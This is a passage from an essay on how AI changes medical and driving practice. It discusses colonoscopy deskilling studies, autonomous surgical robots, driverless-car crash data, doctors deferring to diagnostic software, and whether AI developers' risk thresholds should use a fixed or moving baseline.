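Zhou lists several reasons for caution. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the earlier and later groups, and it is unclear how all the later patients came to be examined without AI. They also did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The later group had more men, but this cannot explain the fall, because men have more adenomas and the detection rate should have gone up.

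A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. The less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of patients at first, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% without it again. For the experienced doctors the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, with no clear difference between stages.

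Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the software is gone. But their trial could have missed a loss. By the last stage, the less experienced doctors had been in the study for about two years on average, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a decline. Some of them also did very few colonoscopies after the software was removed.

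If the Polish decline is real, it affects how people should judge the software as well as the doctors. If the same doctors found adenomas in 30% of patients with AI, that would be 7.6 percentage points above their current rate without it, but only 1.6 points above their earlier rate. The software would look most valuable in the hospitals where it had most weakened doctors' own skills, much as a surgical robot can become necessary because surgeons have lost practice at the older operation.

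The software can also cause unnecessary harm. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, reports a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, growths whose removal may do nothing to prevent cancer. Nobody has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces deaths. Zhou's hospital tried the software for three months, saw no benefit and did not keep it. So turning the software off may cause unnecessary harm when a trainee does it but not when an experienced colleague does.

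### Machines that act alone

Surgical robots in ordinary use move only when a surgeon moves the controls, but researchers have tested more independent ones on animals and animal tissue. In 2022, a team at Johns Hopkins University reported that its robot had stitched cut bowel back together in living pigs with little human help. In 2025, another Johns Hopkins team described a robot that had learned from recordings of surgery. It clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight gallbladders taken from dead pigs without anyone guiding its instruments. However, dead tissue does not bleed or move with breathing, and the robot did only one stage of the operation. These results gave surgeons no new option for their patients, so they could not make anything surgeons did unnecessary.

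AI systems have gone further in diagnosis, where the task can be narrower. Sánchez describes a system that screens for retinal damage without a specialist checking its results. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, it detected 87.2% of those who had the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. Whether a clinic should use it depends on the alternatives. An eye specialist might do better, but in a town without one, the alternative is often no test.

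Philosophers have taken the argument furthest in the case of driving. In *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017), Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argued that companies should not sell driverless cars while the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. They also argued that once the cars pose less risk to other people, humans should stop driving and the law should make them. Nobody would let a robot drive as badly as a drunk person when a better robot was available, and Sparrow and Howard think a sober human will one day compare just as badly with the machines.

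Sparrow and Howard's argument is close to the rule against unnecessary harm. A driver's goal is to get somewhere, and a driverless car would get her there with less harm. If she may object that her goal is to *drive*, which a driverless car cannot do for her, then a man who enjoys driving drunk may object that his goal is to drive drunk. Sparrow and Howard also concentrate on the danger to others, with good reason, because a driver can accept a risk for herself but not for a pedestrian.

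The evidence that driverless cars are safer has become much better since 2017. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues compared human crash rates with those of Waymo's taxis over 56.7 million miles without a driver. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, and 92% fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt. Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage, although the human figures come from public crash records. The comparison covers only ordinary streets in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, so it leaves out motorways and snowy winters. It also covers too few miles to compare deaths alone, because the United States has little more than one road death per 100 million miles driven.

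The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A careful driver can fairly say that she is safer than average, though many careless drivers would say the same. She may also live where no driverless taxi operates. And if having an alternative that is safer for pedestrians were enough to make driving wrong, buses and trains should already have made many car journeys wrong. Most people don't think so, because they consider the lost time and convenience too great a sacrifice.

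A driverless taxi removes much of that excuse, because it goes from door to door. If someone in central Phoenix could take one for about the same price and does not need to drive herself, her driving already looks like an unnecessary risk to other people. This does not imply that anyone should ban human driving in general, least of all on roads where nobody has compared human drivers with driverless taxis.

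### What a diagnosis comes to mean

If most people in a city stopped driving, a woman who still drove might seem reckless even though she drove as well as ever. AI could similarly change how people see a doctor's work. De Boer and Kudina (2022) argue in *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* that discussions of diagnostic software concentrate on measurable risks and neglect changes in what it means to be a responsible doctor.

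People expect a doctor who makes a diagnosis to be able to explain how she reached it. That becomes difficult if she relies on software that has learned from thousands of past cases. Sometimes only the developers understand the program, and then part of the doctor's responsibility is to learn how it works. But with some programs, nobody can trace how they reached an answer. De Boer and Kudina think that doctors then need to be able to question the software's diagnoses without fully understanding them, and that who is responsible for the result remains unsettled.

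Before AI diagnostic software, a doctor who could not explain a diagnosis had probably not made it carefully. Now software might give a diagnosis that is more reliable than the doctor's but impossible to explain. Reliability and explanation used to go together, as the signs of death did before the ventilator, and now somebody has to decide which matters more. The fixed principle against unnecessary harm does not obviously settle this. A patient may reasonably prefer the more accurate answer, or a person who can give reasons.

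IBM trained a system called Watson for Oncology on data from a single hospital in New York. Oncologists in Taiwan noticed that it favoured American ways of prescribing, although Taiwanese patients often receive lower doses to limit side effects. A doctor who followed it without question could have caused side effects that her usual practice would have avoided, so she had to know where its advice came from to use it responsibly.

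Other studies examine how doctors respond when software is wrong. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Even the very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. The researchers had made up the suggestions and included far more errors than a real product would make, so the size of the effect means little. In a smaller study, ten British screening readers found 71% of certain cancers on their own but only 39% when they used software that had missed them. They seem to have treated an unmarked mammogram as a sign that there was no cancer. A second opinion is less reassuring if the second reader has mostly deferred to the first.

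In the preprint *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ranisch and Salloch (2026) use Danaher and Sætra's account of how technology changes morality to ask how agentic AI might affect the relationship between patients and doctors. They use *agentic AI* to mean networks of programs that divide up a task and act on the results, for example by ordering tests or adjusting a dose. They expect a doctor's job to become more like supervising a team of junior colleagues. Patients might rely on the doctor to explain and vouch for what the network has done, while treating her own opinion as one among several. If the network performs better than doctors, failing to use it might come to count as negligence.

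Ranisch and Salloch describe this as informed speculation, and few hospitals have tested anything like it. They say researchers have already documented a loss of skill among doctors, but the Polish colonoscopy study they cite is too weak to establish this. The table separates what researchers have seen from what they expect.

| What may change its meaning | Observed so far | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
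| A doctor's responsibility | Taiwanese oncologists had to correct for where a system had learned | Doctors will vouch for decisions that nobody can fully explain |
| A clear scan | Readers found fewer cancers when software had missed them | Doctors who read scans without AI will seem negligent |
| A doctor's advice | GPT-4 scored 92% on written cases, against 74% for doctors using ordinary resources | Patients will treat the doctor as one voice among several |
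| Empathy | People have sometimes rated chatbots as more empathic than doctors | Patients will care less whether a person is behind the kind words |

In the same trial, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, hardly better than those who couldn't, so GPT-4's own score does not show that doctors would improve by consulting it. The trial included only 50 doctors and six cases.

A change in what a statement means can cause harm even if no one's treatment changes. Suppose a doctor tells a patient, "I read your scan myself, without the computer." Today she might feel well looked after. If everyone came to regard the computer as a basic safety check, she might take the remark as an admission of carelessness and lie awake worrying, although her chance of having cancer was the same. The doctor could avoid this by saying more about what he did and why. The fixed-principle view can account for this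 case, since what a sentence will lead a patient to believe is a fact about her.

Responsibility is a harder case. Ranisch and Salloch propose judging changes by whether they serve medicine's purpose, which they take to be healing. On this view, trust and shared decisions matter largely because they help patients get well, so hospitals may change them if patients do equally well. That seems too permissive. If an AI system changes a woman's dose and makes her ill, and nobody at the hospital can explain why or answer for it, she suffers a loss beyond the illness itself. That loss was also unnecessary if a different design would have kept someone answerable without much difficulty.

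### What people could already do

To judge whether an AI system is dangerous, its developers need a baseline, and they often use what people could do without the system. In its January 2026 constitution, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, Anthropic tells Claude to weigh, among other factors, how much its help would add to what is freely available. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats, compared with a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

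The first baseline changes whenever more information becomes available. The second is fixed, although OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk.

A moving baseline can loosen a rule without anyone rewriting it. If a rule forbids releasing any system that adds more than 5 points to the damage a malicious person could already do, and each new system adds 4, the first system passes. It then becomes part of the baseline, so the second also adds only 4 points and passes. After five releases, a malicious person can do 20 points more damage, four times the limit, even though every developer has followed the rule. If they had all measured from the original baseline, the second release would have brought the total to 8 points and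 failed.

New tools had the opposite effect in surgery, because the rule against unnecessary harm holds a surgeon to the best she could have done, and that improves as tools improve. The developers' rule depends instead on how much a system adds to what would be possible anyway, and each new dangerous tool adds less as the number of such tools grows.

There is still a good case for letting the baseline move, and it fits the counterfactual account of harm. An AI system that refuses to explain what any library explains protects nobody and leaves a student without an answer. A fixed baseline also goes out of date. By 2035, a kind of help that everyone had been using for ten years might still count as dangerous compared with the tools of 2021, and the safeguards would burden people for little benefit. Anyone who fixes the baseline must also justify the choice of year.

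The case for a fixed baseline is that harms add up even when no single contribution is large. If the baseline moves, a developer can cite its own last product as proof that people already had the dangerous ability, and competitors can excuse one another in the same way. A moving baseline also permits the most when the world has become most dangerous, which is when people have the most reason to be careful.

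A developer could use both baselines, because they suit different decisions. When handling a single request, it can reasonably ask what refusing would prevent today. When deciding whether to release a new system, it should also add up the changes since a fixed date and exclude its own earlier products from what "people could already do". The Polish hospitals could use two baselines as well. A doctor deciding whether to switch on the software for this afternoon's patient needs to know how well she now does without it, while a hospital judging whether the software has been good for patients has to compare its results with the 28.4% its doctors managed before the software was introduced.
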